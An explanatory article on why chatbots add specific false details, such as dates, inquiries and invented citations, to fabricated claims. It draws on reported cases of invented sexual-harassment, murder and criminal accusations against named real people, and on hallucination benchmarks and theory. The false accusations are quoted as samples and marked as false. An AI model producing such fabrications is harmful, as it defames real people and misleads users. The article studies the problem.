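# Why Language Models Add Specific Corroborating Detail to Fabricated Claims

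## What counts as added detail in a fabricated claim?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Meta AI, sometimes produce false statements that they did not copy from any source. Researchers usually call these hallucinations or confabulations. Many come with specific details, such as a date, an official inquiry, a resignation, or a newspaper article. These details are often false too, and a reader usually cannot tell that from the text alone.

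### The Meta AI test

In April 2024 a tipster sent City & State, a magazine that covers New York politics, a screenshot from Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook Messenger. The tipster had typed in a state lawmaker's name and the words "sexual harassment", and the chatbot had described an incident that never happened. Reporters then tried the same thing with over a dozen lawmakers from both parties, according to City & State's *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment* (2024). For most of the names they got similar stories, with invented allegations, investigations and punishments, in particular the loss of committee assignments. One reply described a lawmaker resigning in a year when that person was not in office. Two others began by stating that there was no credible evidence of any allegation, then described allegations anyway. Another described criticism of a top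 elected official for failing to act against a state senator called Chinedu Ochi, who does not exist.

The result depended a good deal on how the reporters asked. When they asked directly whether a person had been accused of sexual harassment, the chatbot often correctly answered that it could find no information, and added some background with links to sources. It produced no false allegations about very prominent politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Chuck Schumer. The free version of ChatGPT produced none when the reporters gave it a lawmaker's name and the same two words. So the test documents a failure of one product under one sort of prompt, and "most of over a dozen" is too imprecise to use as an error rate.

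In the following weeks, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, had her office repeat the test, and Meta's chatbot cited articles from The New York Times and CBS News that neither outlet had published, according to City & State's *State AG demands answers about Meta AI chatbot's false accusations* (2024). The false stories that the magazine's own reporters saw never included source links. City & State's *Bill to add AI disclaimers appears ready to pass this session* (2024) reports that at least one reply gave an invented name for an accuser. Meta apologized. Parvini's *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (2025) has since reported a suit by a conservative activist over statements that the same chatbot allegedly made about him.

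### Three kinds of detail

Most of these stories make one central claim, that a particular lawmaker faced an accusation of sexual harassment. Anything a reader could remove without changing that claim can be treated as added detail. In the Meta AI replies, this detail falls into three kinds.

Circumstantial detail ties the claim to a date, a place or a number, such as the year of the resignation. The accuser's name has a similar effect. Institutional detail reports that an official body or office-holder acted, for example by investigating, ruling, resigning or removing someone from a committee. It implies that people with the power to check the accusation took it seriously. Documentary detail refers to a text that a reader could in principle find, such as an article, a quotation or a case number. The citations that James's office received are an example.

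Some kinds of detail are easier to disprove than others. Anyone can search a newspaper's archive and find no such article, or compare a resignation date with a term of office. An investigation is harder to rule out because an official inquiry may be confidential, in which case the lack of a public record proves little. One sentence can also contain several kinds of detail. In "resigned in 2015", the verb is institutional detail and the year is circumstantial detail, and in the Meta AI case the year revealed that the story was false.

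Models add detail that nobody requested. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave a wrong title and added a university and a wrong year: Carnegie Mellon in 2002, Harvard in 2005, and MIT in 2007. The title is the fabricated claim itself, because the question asked for it, and the university and year are the added detail.

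Some false or colorful text falls outside the definition. A model that repeats an error from its training data is misinformed, and de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, do not count this as confabulation. Fiction on request does not count either. Colorful detail is harder to classify. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, reproduces an account that ChatGPT generated in October 2023 of the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In it, Major emerges soaked and smiling while photographers and journalists record the scene, and he jokes about it in later interviews. A month later, the same prompt produced a reply that no such incident was on record. The smile adds little support to the claim, but the photographers add more because their presence implies that there should be pictures. A detail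 is corroborating if it makes the claim seem better supported to a reader. The term implies no motive, and whether training rewards detail because it persuades is a separate question.

### How a model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then picks one, usually with some randomness among the more likely options, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Fisher's example is "The dog barks at the", which might continue with "cat" or "postman". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) formally describes a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens.

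Suppose the text so far is "The senator resigned in". Plausible next tokens include a month, a year and the word "disgrace". The software picks one and adds it to the text, which then shapes the next token. Nothing in this loop checks whether the senator resigned. Some chatbots also run a web search and add the results to the text that the model continues, but the model still writes its answer the same way.

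The loop produces true sentences too. "The capital of France is" leads to "Paris" because that wording is far more common in the training text than the same sentence with "Berlin". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) says that the same process of statistical prediction yields both accurate and inaccurate output, and that the risk of inaccurate output is particularly relevant with open-ended prompts that call for long answers. A name followed by "sexual harassment" is a very open-ended prompt, which may be part of why the direct question did better in the Meta AI test.

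Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to what the model learns in training, which has two main stages. Writing one token at a time probably doesn't explain all of them, since, as they point out, human speakers also produce one word at a time.

In pretraining, developers run a very large collection of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. The resulting base model is good at continuing almost any sort of text. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations, people's ratings of its answers, or test scores, until it behaves like an assistant that answers questions. They often also try to reduce false statements at this stage.

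### Exactness, doubt and probability

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Those answers are wrong partly because they are so exact. Specificity, or granularity, is how exact a statement is. "30 September" is more specific than "sometime in autumn", and here the vaguer answer would have been true. Replacing an exact statement with a less exact one that is more likely to be true is called coarsening. A hedge such as "probably 3 July" expresses doubt but keeps the same wrong date. Abstention means declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know", and the birthday prompt came close to requesting this. The two Meta AI replies that began by denying any credible evidence had the weakness of a hedge in an extreme form, because they then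 made the allegations unchanged.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the common example of a weather forecast. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, about 70% of the statements to which a calibrated chatbot assigns 70% confidence are true. But a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

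Probability theory puts a limit on what detail can do for a claim. For any claim A and detail B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

The second factor is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and the product cannot exceed P(A). This is the conjunction rule, which means that a claim plus a detail can never be more probable than the claim alone, though people often judge otherwise. The same reasoning applies to more exact answers. Every birthday on 30 September is a birthday in autumn, so the exact date cannot be more probable than the season.

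This example uses invented probabilities for a story like those in the Meta AI case. The core claim, that somebody accused the lawmaker, has a probability of 0.5. If that claim is true, the stated date has a probability of 0.3 of being right. If both are true, the probability that an inquiry followed is 0.2. The claim with its date then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the whole story has a probability of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. The whole story therefore has a 97% chance of being wrong somewhere, compared with 50% for the accusation alone.

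The 0.03 is the probability that the whole story is true. The accusation alone still has a probability of 0.5, and in most of the cases where it is true (0.47 out of 0.50), at least one of the two details is false. Detail from a person can also be good evidence for the core claim, because a witness who can give the date and the investigator's name has probably had some contact with the events. That inference depends on such details being hard to get for someone who was not there, but a language model can produce them for events that never happened.

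The model also multiplies probabilities as it writes, but these are probabilities of which words come next, which are easy to confuse with the probability that a claim is true. After "resigned in", a year may be very likely to follow, even though any particular year is unlikely to be right and there may have been no resignation at all.

### Hallucination, confabulation, bullshit

The three common names for these errors suggest different things about what happens inside the model. "Hallucination", the best known, implies that the model perceives things, though not that it intends to deceive. In psychiatry the word means a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a language model has no sensory experiences to get wrong.

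They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing incorrect narrative details without recognizing them as incorrect. This definition is close to the present subject because it includes detail and excludes deceit. *Confabulation* (2024) likewise lists among the reasons for the word's popularity that it better signals a lack of malicious intent, though it counts both terms as anthropomorphic. De Boer and colleagues accept the comparison with patients for behavior, since patients and models both fill gaps with something coherent, but reject it for the underlying mechanism.

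Researchers disagree on how widely to apply the word. NIST uses it for any false content that a system presents with confidence, and includes output that contradicts what the system has just written, so the two self-contradicting Meta AI replies would qualify on both grounds. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant factors such as the random seed. Its example is a question about a cancer drug's target that a model answers correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) requires nearly the opposite, that the output stay wrong whatever anyone changes at the time of answering, so the cancer drug answer would not qualify. NIST's broad sense is safer for the Meta AI replies because City & State did not sort them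 by either of the narrower criteria.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. He thought bullshitters intend to deceive, but less about the facts than about what they are doing, because they want the audience to think they are trying to get things right. That intent is hard to attribute to software that may have none. Fisher drops the requirement of intent and proposes that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question with content it has not first assessed for truth. She thinks suitable safeguards can prevent this. *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) rejects the Frankfurt-style criticism of ChatGPT altogether, arguing that it has implausible implications and incoherent aims.

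Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measure this idea in *Machine Bullshit*. They ask a model in multiple-choice form whether a statement is true, take the probability it puts on "true" as its internal belief, and compare that with what it asserts elsewhere. Their index is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the two. When the index is near 1, the model's assertions barely correlate with its beliefs. When it is near 0, they correlate strongly, so a false assertion is an honest mistake if the correlation is positive and a lie if it is negative. Replies alone aren't enough to calculate the index, because an invented investigation reads the same whether the model's internal probability for it was high or low. The reporters who tested Meta AI had only the replies.

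## What do documented cases show, and how common are they?

In several cases since 2023, the person a chatbot described, or someone acting for them, has listed the errors in the chatbot's answer. Readers can use these lists to sort the details of a false story into those that are true, those that are invented, and those that are true of someone else.

### Invented events

In an early case from 2023, Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and told it to include at least five examples with quotes from newspaper articles. *Defamed by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2023) reproduces the fourth example, in which ChatGPT said that a former student at Georgetown University Law Center had accused Jonathan Turley of making inappropriate comments on a class trip. ChatGPT then quoted a Washington Post article of 21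 March 2018, in which a "complaint" alleged that he had tried to touch her on a law school trip to Alaska.

Almost every specific detail in ChatGPT's account is false. Turley has never taught at Georgetown, taken students on a trip of any kind, or been accused of sexual harassment, and the Post article does not exist. He is a law professor at George Washington University, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?* ChatGPT therefore got his profession right but named the wrong employer, a university with a similar name in the same city.

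Volokh's prompt accounts for some of the detail, because he had asked for newspaper quotations. He had not asked for the mentions of Alaska or a formal complaint. Turley adds that ChatGPT appears to have made up accusations against two other professors in the same reply.

A much shorter prompt can produce a more detailed story. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. The privacy group noyb (2025) reproduces the answer in a complaint it filed for him with Norway's data protection authority. ChatGPT described him as the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. The answer also included a conviction for murdering them and attempting to murder a third son, a 21-year prison sentence, and claims that the case had shocked the nation and received wide media coverage.

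According to noyb, nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But Trondheim is his hometown, and he does have three sons. The group also says that the gap between the two ages is close to the real one, although the real figure is redacted in the published complaint. ChatGPT also stated that 21 years is the maximum penalty in Norway, which a reader could check, but confirming it would not show that there was a trial.

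Nobody has established where the true details came from. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat. His earlier messages may have mentioned the town or the family, but noyb released only a screenshot of the one answer. ChatGPT may also have guessed the town correctly, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. The Decoder's journalists tried five chatbots, including ChatGPT, and could not reproduce the story. noyb says people using other accounts could reproduce it, but has not published evidence of this.

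All of this is the complainant's account, and no authority has ruled on it. noyb's case page lists the complaint as pending a year and eight months after filing, with the Irish regulator now leading the case.

### Real events, wrong person

Martin Bernklau reported on criminal trials in Germany for years. When he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot, it described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers. According to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Copilot had attributed to him the crimes of people whose trials he had covered.

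The article's author, the computing lecturer Simon Thorne, thinks the model's training text included Bernklau's reports, where his name repeatedly appeared next to those crimes. This is plausible, but Thorne infers it from how language models work and did not test it. Microsoft responded by giving Copilot a fixed reply about the case, which states that Bernklau is not guilty of any of the accusations.

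Turley's Alaska trip and Bernklau's criminal record are false in different ways. The trip is composed detail, which matches no event or document and which the model put together from words that fit. The criminal record is borrowed detail, which is true of some person or thing but which the model attached to the wrong one. The distinction applies to whole statements, because nearly every word in a fabricated story refers to something real. Alaska, Georgetown and The Washington Post all exist, but a Post article about Turley in Alaska does not, so that detail is composed.

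Detail borrowed from real events is harder to catch than invented detail. A search for the Post article finds nothing, but a reader who looks up one of Bernklau's supposed crimes may find a real trial and a news report with his name at the top, and then has to notice that the name is a byline. Checking that the detail is real is not enough in such a case, because the error is in linking it to the person.

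Many fabricated stories contain both kinds. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit between the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, and the attorney general of Washington State. ChatGPT answered that the foundation had sued Mark Walters, a radio host, for fraud and embezzlement. The foundation and the lawsuit were real, but Walters had nothing to do with either, and ChatGPT made up the embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI over this, and a Georgia court dismissed his claim in May 2025, according to *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware court opinion (Adams, 2026). Nieman Lab incorrectly states that his suit succeeded. ABA Journal describes another mixed case, in which ChatGPT stated that a fellow cartoonist had accused Ted Rall of plagiarism and that the two had a "contentious" relationship. The other cartoonist is real, but he is Rall's friend and never accused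 him of anything.

The pond, the ages and the date in Holmen's story could be either composed or borrowed. A search of newspaper archives by noyb found no link between his name and any murder case, which makes a mix-up with a namesake less likely. The details could still have come from a report about another family, which the search would have missed because the report would not contain Holmen's name.

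### The Starbuck lawsuit

Robby Starbuck, the conservative activist who had sued Meta, brought a similar suit against Google in October 2025. He bases it on 22 outputs from Google's AI products, dated 14 August to 17 October 2025, all of which he alleges are false. Some include very specific claims, such as that he was convicted of assault in 2001, or that he shot a man in the leg with a 9mm handgun and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. An ex-wife who does not exist appears on 15 August among the women he supposedly abused, and again on 19 August, this time with restraining orders and criminal charges. Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI invented the sources it gave for its claims.

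On 24 July 2026 the Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss the suit, which now moves to discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence. She did not find that Google defamed anyone, because on a motion to dismiss a Delaware court takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks only whether it is reasonably conceivable that he could win. Adams writes that she intends to convey "no agreement with the truth" of what the complaint asserts. Google does not argue that the outputs are true. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that a Google spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, that the company had addressed in 2023. But all 22 outputs in the suit are from 2025, and Adams treats the 2023 statements as background.

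One repeated claim may come from news about an earlier fabrication. Four of the 22 outputs include the false claim that Starbuck was involved in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta's chatbot had made the same claim, and Starbuck sued Meta over it six months before he sued Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). By August 2025, news articles about the Meta suit had mentioned both him and the riot, and Google's systems may have drawn on them. This is only a guess, and the two companies' models may have produced the claim independently.

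Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google replied that the admission is unreliable because Starbuck himself argues that the AI routinely gets facts about him wrong. Adams let the allegation stand because it is at least possible that the system tracks such things. A language model can generate a seven-digit figure without access to any database, even though such an exact number looks as if it came from one.

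### How often models fabricate

These cases became public because they were shocking and because somebody recognized that the story was false. Volokh was already writing an article on whether ChatGPT's makers could be liable for libel. A wrong founding date for a small festival rarely makes the news, even if such errors are far more common. The cases therefore show that a certain kind of fabrication happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

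To measure how often models fabricate, researchers ask them many questions to which any specific answer must be false. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, made up more than 60,000 terms and names by cutting real ones into parts and recombining them, so that "nuclear chemistry", for example, became "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any invented term or name that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They then asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify the replies that abstained, and counted all others as hallucinations.

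Jung and Gonen ran the full test on six widely used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On average, the models hallucinated on 16.2% of the questions about whether something exists and on 33.4% of the questions about what it means. Rates differ widely between models. The table gives hallucination rates, in percent, for four of the 21 models they tested, on a subset of about 1,000 invented names such as "Octave of Florian" (a holiday) and "Dock Hill miners' strike".

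| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning (OpenAI) | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |

GPT-OSS 20B, the most striking of the four, almost always expressed doubt or said no when asked whether a thing existed, but it gave a location for about four in five things when the question assumed they existed. Meta AI similarly did better when reporters asked directly whether there had been an accusation.

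Llama's low rates are less impressive than they look, because the models that abstain most on invented things also tend to abstain more on real ones. The test's invented names are for events, works and places, not for people like Holmen, and a name missing from a large text collection could still belong to something real. But across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated more strongly with rates on rare real concepts (0.755) than with rates on common ones (0.322). So the results are probably informative about obscure real subjects too.

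Computer code is a useful test because official registries, such as npm for JavaScript, list which packages exist. A package is ready-made code that programmers can install by name. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible requests, such as using a package that does not exist or an algorithm that breaks a mathematical limit. The models wrote ungrounded code in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. When similar requests were possible, they refused only once in 1,547 responses.

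When the request named an invented npm package, the models accepted it as real 94% of the time, though that figure comes from only twelve prompts, each given to all 17 models. The rate was 63% for invented Python packages and 14% for misspelled names of real packages. An obvious flaw in the name seems to make models less likely to accept it. These errors are also a security risk, because an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for people to install it.

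In this study, 66% of the fabrications came with no caveat. In another 19%, the model wrote that the thing might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but still supplied the code. These shares are approximate because the labeling model matched human labels on this question only 67% of the time.

Rates can be much lower when the model is given the relevant documents. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) generated documents from a database, so every fact in them was known, and included trap questions about people or things the documents never mention, or about information a particular document omits. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, the best of 35 open-weight models made up answers to 1.19% of the trap questions. Other top models did so for 5–7%, and the median model for about 25%. These figures are each model's best results across several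 settings.

Models usually fabricated more often when the documents were longer. At 200,000 tokens, none of the 11 models Roig tested had a fabrication rate below 10%, and GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% to about 70%. A model that was good at finding facts could still fabricate often. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered about 90% of the questions on facts contained in a single document, but made up answers to 53% of the trap questions.

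The rates in these three studies range from about 1% to 100%, depending on the model and the type of question, so an average would be meaningless. Much of the spread probably comes from the questions. In the code study, the choice of prompt explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model only 15%. Roig found that the model mattered most, but his trap questions were all very similar.

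None of the three studies tested a proprietary model newer than Gemini 2.5, which came out in 2025, so their rates may not hold for the strongest chatbots of late 2026. Larger models don't necessarily fabricate less. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the code study, fabricated in response to all 22 requests for invented JavaScript and Rust packages, while MiniMax-M3, a smaller model from 2026, did so for half. Web search may help more than size does. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with search often decline to answer questions about invented concepts, probably because the search returns nothing. They expect less benefit for rare real terms, where a search does return something.

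### Detail in false and true answers

All of these rates count fabrications without measuring how much detail each one contains. A reply that invents only a date counts the same as one that also invents an inquiry, a quotation and a newspaper article. In PhantomBench, a false date is often the answer the question asked for, not added detail.

In the code study, MiniMax-M3 was asked about an invented npm package for cleaning up text from users and attributed the package to Microsoft. Dasu and colleagues point out that naming a vendor takes away the reader's reason to check the registry. GPT-OSS 120B supported a false statement about Intel processors with a quotation it attributed to Intel's manual. It also described a nonexistent algorithm in the style of a research paper and credited the algorithm to a mixture of real and invented authors. These examples contain the same kinds of detail as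 the stories about Turley and Starbuck, though they don't involve anyone's reputation.

Examples can't show whether false answers contain more detail than true ones, and the two comparisons here don't settle the question either. In the code study, the median fabrication without a caveat had 2,239 characters, compared with 2,953 for the median refusal, perhaps because a refusal often explains the problem and suggests something that works. This is only weak evidence that fabrications aren't simply wordier, since the fabrications and refusals came from different mixes of prompts and models, and refusals are not the same as true answers. The 2024 paper *Confabulation* compared hallucinated and truthful outputs from existing benchmarks and found that the hallucinated ones were more like stories and more coherent. That fits the cases above, but a text can read more like a story without containing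 more dates, names or citations.

Invented detail can also appear in a reply that correctly abstains. Jung and Gonen reviewed 64 abstentions by hand and saw that 23 made specific factual claims about related subjects. They checked these claims online and found that 11 of the 23 replies contained something false or nonexistent, though all 11 would count as successes in the main results.

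## Why does text prediction produce exact details instead of vague ones?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text that people wrote, and people who write down a date usually know it. The model learns to write a date where a person would, even for events whose dates it never learned.

### Imitating documents

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because of the good reviews. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" works well because people do write sentences like this. But if a program makes up whole sentences like this, nearly all of them will be false. Pretraining optimizes a model to predict text, as the keyboard does, but a chatbot then uses the model to compose it.

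News reports, court records and biographies are full of such details. A trial report gives the defendant's age, the town, the charge and the sentence. A reporter who doesn't know the date of the crime can look it up, leave it out or drop the story, but seldom writes that the date is unknown. The training text therefore contains many dates and few admissions of ignorance. A footnote in the same paper notes that a model is unlikely to continue a sentence with "actually never mind, I have no idea", because the training text lacks such retractions. *Paper close reading*, a 2026 forum post, explains invented birthdays the same way. Sentences about a person's birthday tend to end with something like "May 27th, 1971" rather than "I don't know".

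A model can learn to be vague from documents such as a biography that gives a medieval merchant's birth year as "around 1340". But it learns to be vague where writers lack a date, not where it lacks one itself. The writer of an obituary knew when the person was born. The model may not have learned that date, but most of the thousands of other obituaries in its training text gave a birth date, so it is likely to give one too.

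The false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen fits this account, since its ages, town, month and prison term are what a court report would contain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers that look like glossary entries. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude described an investment fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, although the fund's supposed name doesn't match the letters.

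These examples come from finished chatbots, so they are weak evidence about pretraining. A direct test would train two models on the same events, one from text with full dates and one from text with only years, and then ask both about events that neither text mentions. None of these sources reports such a test. The document-imitation account is mostly an inference from what pretraining optimizes.

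### Calibrated and nearly always wrong

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to a certain bridge having opened in 2012, but has no information about the day. 2012 was a leap year, so each day in it has a probability of 0.9 / 366, or about 0.25%. Suppose also that 80% of the sentences about bridge openings in the training text give a full date and the other 20% give only the year. A model that imitates this text will do the same. If the bridge did open in 2012, 1,000 answers would divide roughly like this:

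| Form of the answer | Answers | Right year | Entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full date | 800 | 720 | 2 |
| Year only | 200 | 180 | 180 |

About 99.75% of the full dates are wrong, although most have the right year. The model's probabilities are still well calibrated, because it gives each day in 2012 a probability of 0.25%, and over many such bridges, about 0.25% of the dates with that probability will be right. Software that always picked the most likely token would give the same date every time, and that date would still have a 0.25% chance of being right.

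The model includes a full date if people usually do when writing about bridges, but which date it gives depends on what it learned about this bridge. In English, a single preposition often determines the form of the date, because "The bridge opened on" has to continue with a day, while "The bridge opened in" can continue with a year. But a system that composed whole sentences at once would have the same problem if it gave full dates as often as people do.

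The example is simplified, because the form of the date and the model's information about it are probably related in practice. Writers may give full dates more often for famous events, which are also the events a model learns best. This would make exact answers somewhat more reliable than in the table, but a model would still be prone to giving wrong exact dates for obscure events that writers usually date exactly.

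### Uncertainty across samples

Asking a model the same question several times reveals its uncertainty. When asked repeatedly for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave a different date each time, which suggests that it had almost no information about it. Each date looks as definite as a correct statement that Einstein was born on 14 March, so a user who asks only once can't tell whether the model would give the same date again.

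In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied how informative it is when a model's answers to the same question disagree. They asked a model each question 50 times and grouped answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They treated the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 evaluations on math problems and factual questions, using models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

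Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated. When 70% of the samples agreed on an answer, that answer was right about 70% of the time. This was true even of models with a billion parameters or fewer. Many post-trained models were overconfident, and writing out reasoning before the answer made base models less well calibrated on math problems.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration to how pretraining works. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability slightly would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such easy improvements. They prove part of this argument and support the rest with experiments.

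So a base model can have usable information about its own uncertainty that doesn't appear in any single answer. But the questions in these tests had short answers, so the result may not extend to details that a model adds without being asked in the middle of a long text.

The wording of a single text can express uncertainty. *SelfReflect* (2025) proposes that models write a summary of all the answers they might give, including which is most likely. "In 2012" is a very short summary of this kind because it covers 366 possible dates, whereas ordinary sampling picks one of them. Some methods for reducing invented detail compare many samples to find a broader phrase like this.

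### The pretraining error bound

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2023 that a model that predicts text well must write some falsehoods, even under ideal conditions. The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch. It assumes that the training documents contain no errors and at most one such fact each, that false statements far outnumber true ones, and that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true.

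The proof relies on an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is an estimate of how often further text would state a fact that the training text lacks. A calibrated model makes new statements about that often. It can't tell the true ones from the false, and since false ones are far more numerous, nearly all of its new statements will be false. With a probability of at least 99%,

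hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. If half of all posts about lunch appear only once, about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunch should be false.

"Calibrated" here means that the model makes certain statements about as often as people do in their writing. A model can be calibrated in this sense and still state many things that are false.

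In September 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". They also covered errors of other kinds, by comparing writing with the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They then set up a quiz called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the quiz, because it gives every text a probability. If the probability of an item is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the model's verdict counts as "valid". Otherwise it counts as "error". The result is

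error rate ≥ 2 × (share of quiz items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is wrong. δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

A model can misjudge an item in two ways. It may give an error a probability above the threshold, in which case it will sometimes write that error. Or it may give a valid text a probability below the threshold. If many valid texts fall below it, they make up a sizable share of real writing, and a model with a small δ must have a similar share of its own output below the threshold. Valid texts with such low probabilities can account for only a little of that share, at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, so the rest is errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid texts and errors each make up half of the quiz.

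For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about half a percent. A model that misjudges 10% of the quiz items will therefore have an error rate of at least about 19% minus δ. Pretraining keeps δ small because, if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues give the same reason for calibrated answers.

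Kalai and colleagues apply the result to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, by counting those that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The birthdays seen once are used to estimate how many are missing from the text altogether, so they need not be the ones the model gets wrong. The bound is nearly tight, because the paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate is barely higher.

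### Abstention and novelty

Some systems can avoid false statements despite the bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text very badly, so its δ is large. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and they add in their 2026 version that a model with good post-training should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

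Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not cure most hallucinations, according to the 2026 version, because the bound already allows for plenty of abstentions in that text. A base model learns how often people abstain on a certain kind of question, but this doesn't teach it to abstain on the questions where it lacks the answer.

Poor calibration doesn't prevent hallucination by itself either. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements absent from its training text. Under the main assumptions of the 2023 theorem, a model must innovate to hallucinate, and a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text alone doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating. In this framework, a fact is a statement that the source of the training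 text could produce, so the result doesn't cover truths that a model might work out by reasoning.

Abstaining when unsure also withholds correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. The model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its errors to 5%, because its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. In the bridge example, a model that abstained whenever it didn't know the day would also withhold the year, which it probably has right.

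### Error and exactness

The theorem explains why exact details are wrong better than it explains why they are exact. The version for arbitrary facts assumes exact answers. Its possible responses to a birthday question are the 365 dates and "I don't know", which excludes "in autumn", and the prompt in the paper's example asked for a day and a month. The general version allows vaguer statements, but it only bounds the total share of errors and doesn't predict how many answers will name a day and how many a season.

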